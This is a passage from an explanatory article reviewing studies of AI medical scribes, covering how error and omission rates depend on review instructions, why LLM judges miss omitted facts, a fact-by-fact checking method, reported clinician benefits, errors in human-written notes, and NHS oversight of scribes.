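Leaving out the diagnosis is the opposite of what regression toward typical content would predict, because a typical note includes one. All 53 of these findings came from Scribe A, so its note format is probably the cause.

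These judgements are rough, because Fox and colleagues didn't measure how common each entry is in real notes. Researchers could count how often the correct entry and the wrong one appear in a large collection of notes. If scribes favour typical content, the wrong entry should usually be more common.

### Why error rates disagree

Earlier studies found that most errors were omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had people read out scripts based on 11 real appointments. Two commercial scribes produced 44 notes with 127 errors in total. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. Fox and colleagues cite two more audits in which omissions made up 76% and 86% of errors, but omissions were only 23.1% of their own findings.

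To see how much the counting method matters, they reviewed 115 of their notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors. This time the instruction was to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors kept | Notes with an error | Omissions among errors kept |
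|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of errors kept from 9.3% to 79.0%. A report on the same notes could therefore claim that about a quarter contain an error or that nearly all do. Neither is the true rate, because the rate depends on which errors matter.

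The change in instruction doesn't explain the disagreement about omissions, though. Even in the lenient review, only 28% of the errors kept were classed as omissions, compared with 54–86% in the earlier audits. The low share came from the search stage, where omissions made up 31% of the errors proposed for these notes. The earlier auditors may have looked harder for missing facts, and the products also differed.

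The strict review also rejected some omissions because the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. This was the reason for 10 of 40 sampled rejections. A clinician who expects to find an allergy under "Allergies" might still count it as missing.

Rates also depend on their denominator. Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences. These figures are far below 31.3%, but a note had about 29 sentences on average. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, about 35% of notes (1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹) would contain at least one. The omission rate is low partly because the transcript total includes greetings and small talk that no note needs, but it still amounts to nearly four omitted sentences per note.

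The doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were much more common, so there were more serious omissions (286) than serious hallucinations (84). All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, when they wrote the paper.

Studies that measure omissions the same way can report similar rates. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), doctors reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Fox and colleagues reported omissions in 15.4% of notes.

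### Why omissions stay hidden

Biro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find omissions harder to spot than other errors. Clinicians can see a wrong statement in the note, but to notice that something is missing, they have to remember the conversation, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

Companies often use a second language model, known as an LLM judge, to compare notes with transcripts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice missing facts. To create notes with a known gap, they had a model list the facts in each transcript, used the list to correct and complete an existing note, and then removed one fact from a copy.

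Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed a later check. The final test included 293 notes with an omission. The fact was completely gone in 150 of them, a fragment remained in 86, and a full second mention remained in 57. Another 202 notes had a false statement added or a true one altered.

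The researchers tried eight versions of a judge, varying whether it looked for missing information as well as false statements, gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and ran once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the flawed note below the intact one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 79–94% on added or altered statements but only 50–63% on omissions.

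In practice, a judge sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. The best score-based version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is hardly better than chance. Rewording the prompt didn't make the judges usable.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can check a false statement against the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. A note that omits an unusual fact can also look like a complete note about a more ordinary patient. People may not have this weakness. The paper cites an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. This is some evidence against Biro and colleagues' suggestion, although checking a message differs from remembering a consultation.

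### Checking one fact at a time

Judges did better when they had specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes doubtful or repeated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
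4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The last step matters because an average would hide the missing fact. Omitting one fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts covered by only 2.6 percentage points, and even the complete notes averaged 95.3%. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule in step 4 caught 20.6%.

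A cheaper alternative is to do the listing and checking in one long prompt, but this works only if the judge has room to reason before it answers. The table gives the results for the full test set.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | – |
| Best ordinary judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
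| List of facts with separate verdicts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The more expensive method names the missing fact, so a clinician can look for it directly. The single prompt gives only a score.

Both the list of facts and the separate verdicts help the judge detect omissions. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 57% at telling notes with omissions from intact ones. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

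Both methods still miss most omissions. The hardest to catch are those where the fact appears under another heading. Of these 57 omissions, the list with separate verdicts caught none and the single prompt caught 4. A clinician who reads only one section of the note could miss the fact too. The list method is also worse than ordinary judges at detecting added or altered statements, so it can't replace them.

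The methods also produced many more false alarms on real notes from the three scribes. The list method flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the strict review had probably missed real omissions. Resetting the single prompt's threshold cut its false alarms to 5%, but it then caught only 32% of the notes with an omission.

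A fact also has to be on the list before the judge can check it. For some scenarios, the researchers compared the model's lists with lists made by the people who wrote the scenarios, and the model had found 646 of 650 facts. They didn't test rare and common facts separately. The researchers designed the method themselves, and one of the ordinary judges they compared it with comes from Composo's commercial product.

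Having a model list facts before it writes a note doesn't necessarily improve the note. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract facts first, 25 notes contained 25 serious hallucinations and 47 serious omissions, compared with 4 and 24 with a structured prompt. A later version of that prompt, which asked for important negative findings and allowed the status "unknown", reduced these to 1 hallucination and 10 omissions. Allowing "unknown" gives the model an alternative to inventing the usual entry, but several instructions changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much this one helped.

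### Benefits to clinicians

Clinicians report benefits from AI scribes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomized trial of 238 doctors in which two scribe products reduced the doctors' reported workload. According to the review, the evidence for time savings is much weaker. In another randomized trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (2026), doctors spent about 9.5% less time on notes but had to correct some clinically significant errors.

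In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using an AI scribe. The study had no control group, so the scribe may not have caused the whole drop.

Comparisons of note quality have had mixed results. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of notes and scored the AI versions 37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' own. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which eleven AI scribes did worse than human note-takers on every measure.

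*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe matched human scribes for adults but wrote worse notes for children. This could be due to a bias toward typical patients, or to the fact that a parent often speaks for the child in these visits.

### Errors in notes written by people

Clinicians also record examinations that may not have happened. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, by Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. The observers could confirm only 53.2% of the body systems that the doctors recorded examining and 38.5% of the groups of symptoms they recorded asking about. The observers may have missed some of the unconfirmed examinations and questions, but probably not all of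 them.

AI scribes may have learned from notes like these. If many notes describe examinations that nobody performed, a model trained on them will predict examinations more often than doctors perform them. Accurate records would then be better training data, even if they looked less complete.

Human notes leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. This result can't be compared directly with the 31.3% figure for scribes, because the checks were different. Asgari and colleagues used the same method to check both kinds of notes, and found that clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. However, the clinicians worked from transcripts and belonged to the company's own team.

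### Relying on the clinician's signature

In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device, a decision that relies on that review. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use and that the patient organization Healthwatch England has found errors in drug names and diagnoses.

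NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no agreed way to calculate one. Two suppliers could therefore report very different rates for equally good products.

Nobody knows how many of these errors clinicians catch before they sign. Fox and colleagues propose giving clinicians the notes from their study to review at a realistic speed, then counting how many of the verified errors they correct.
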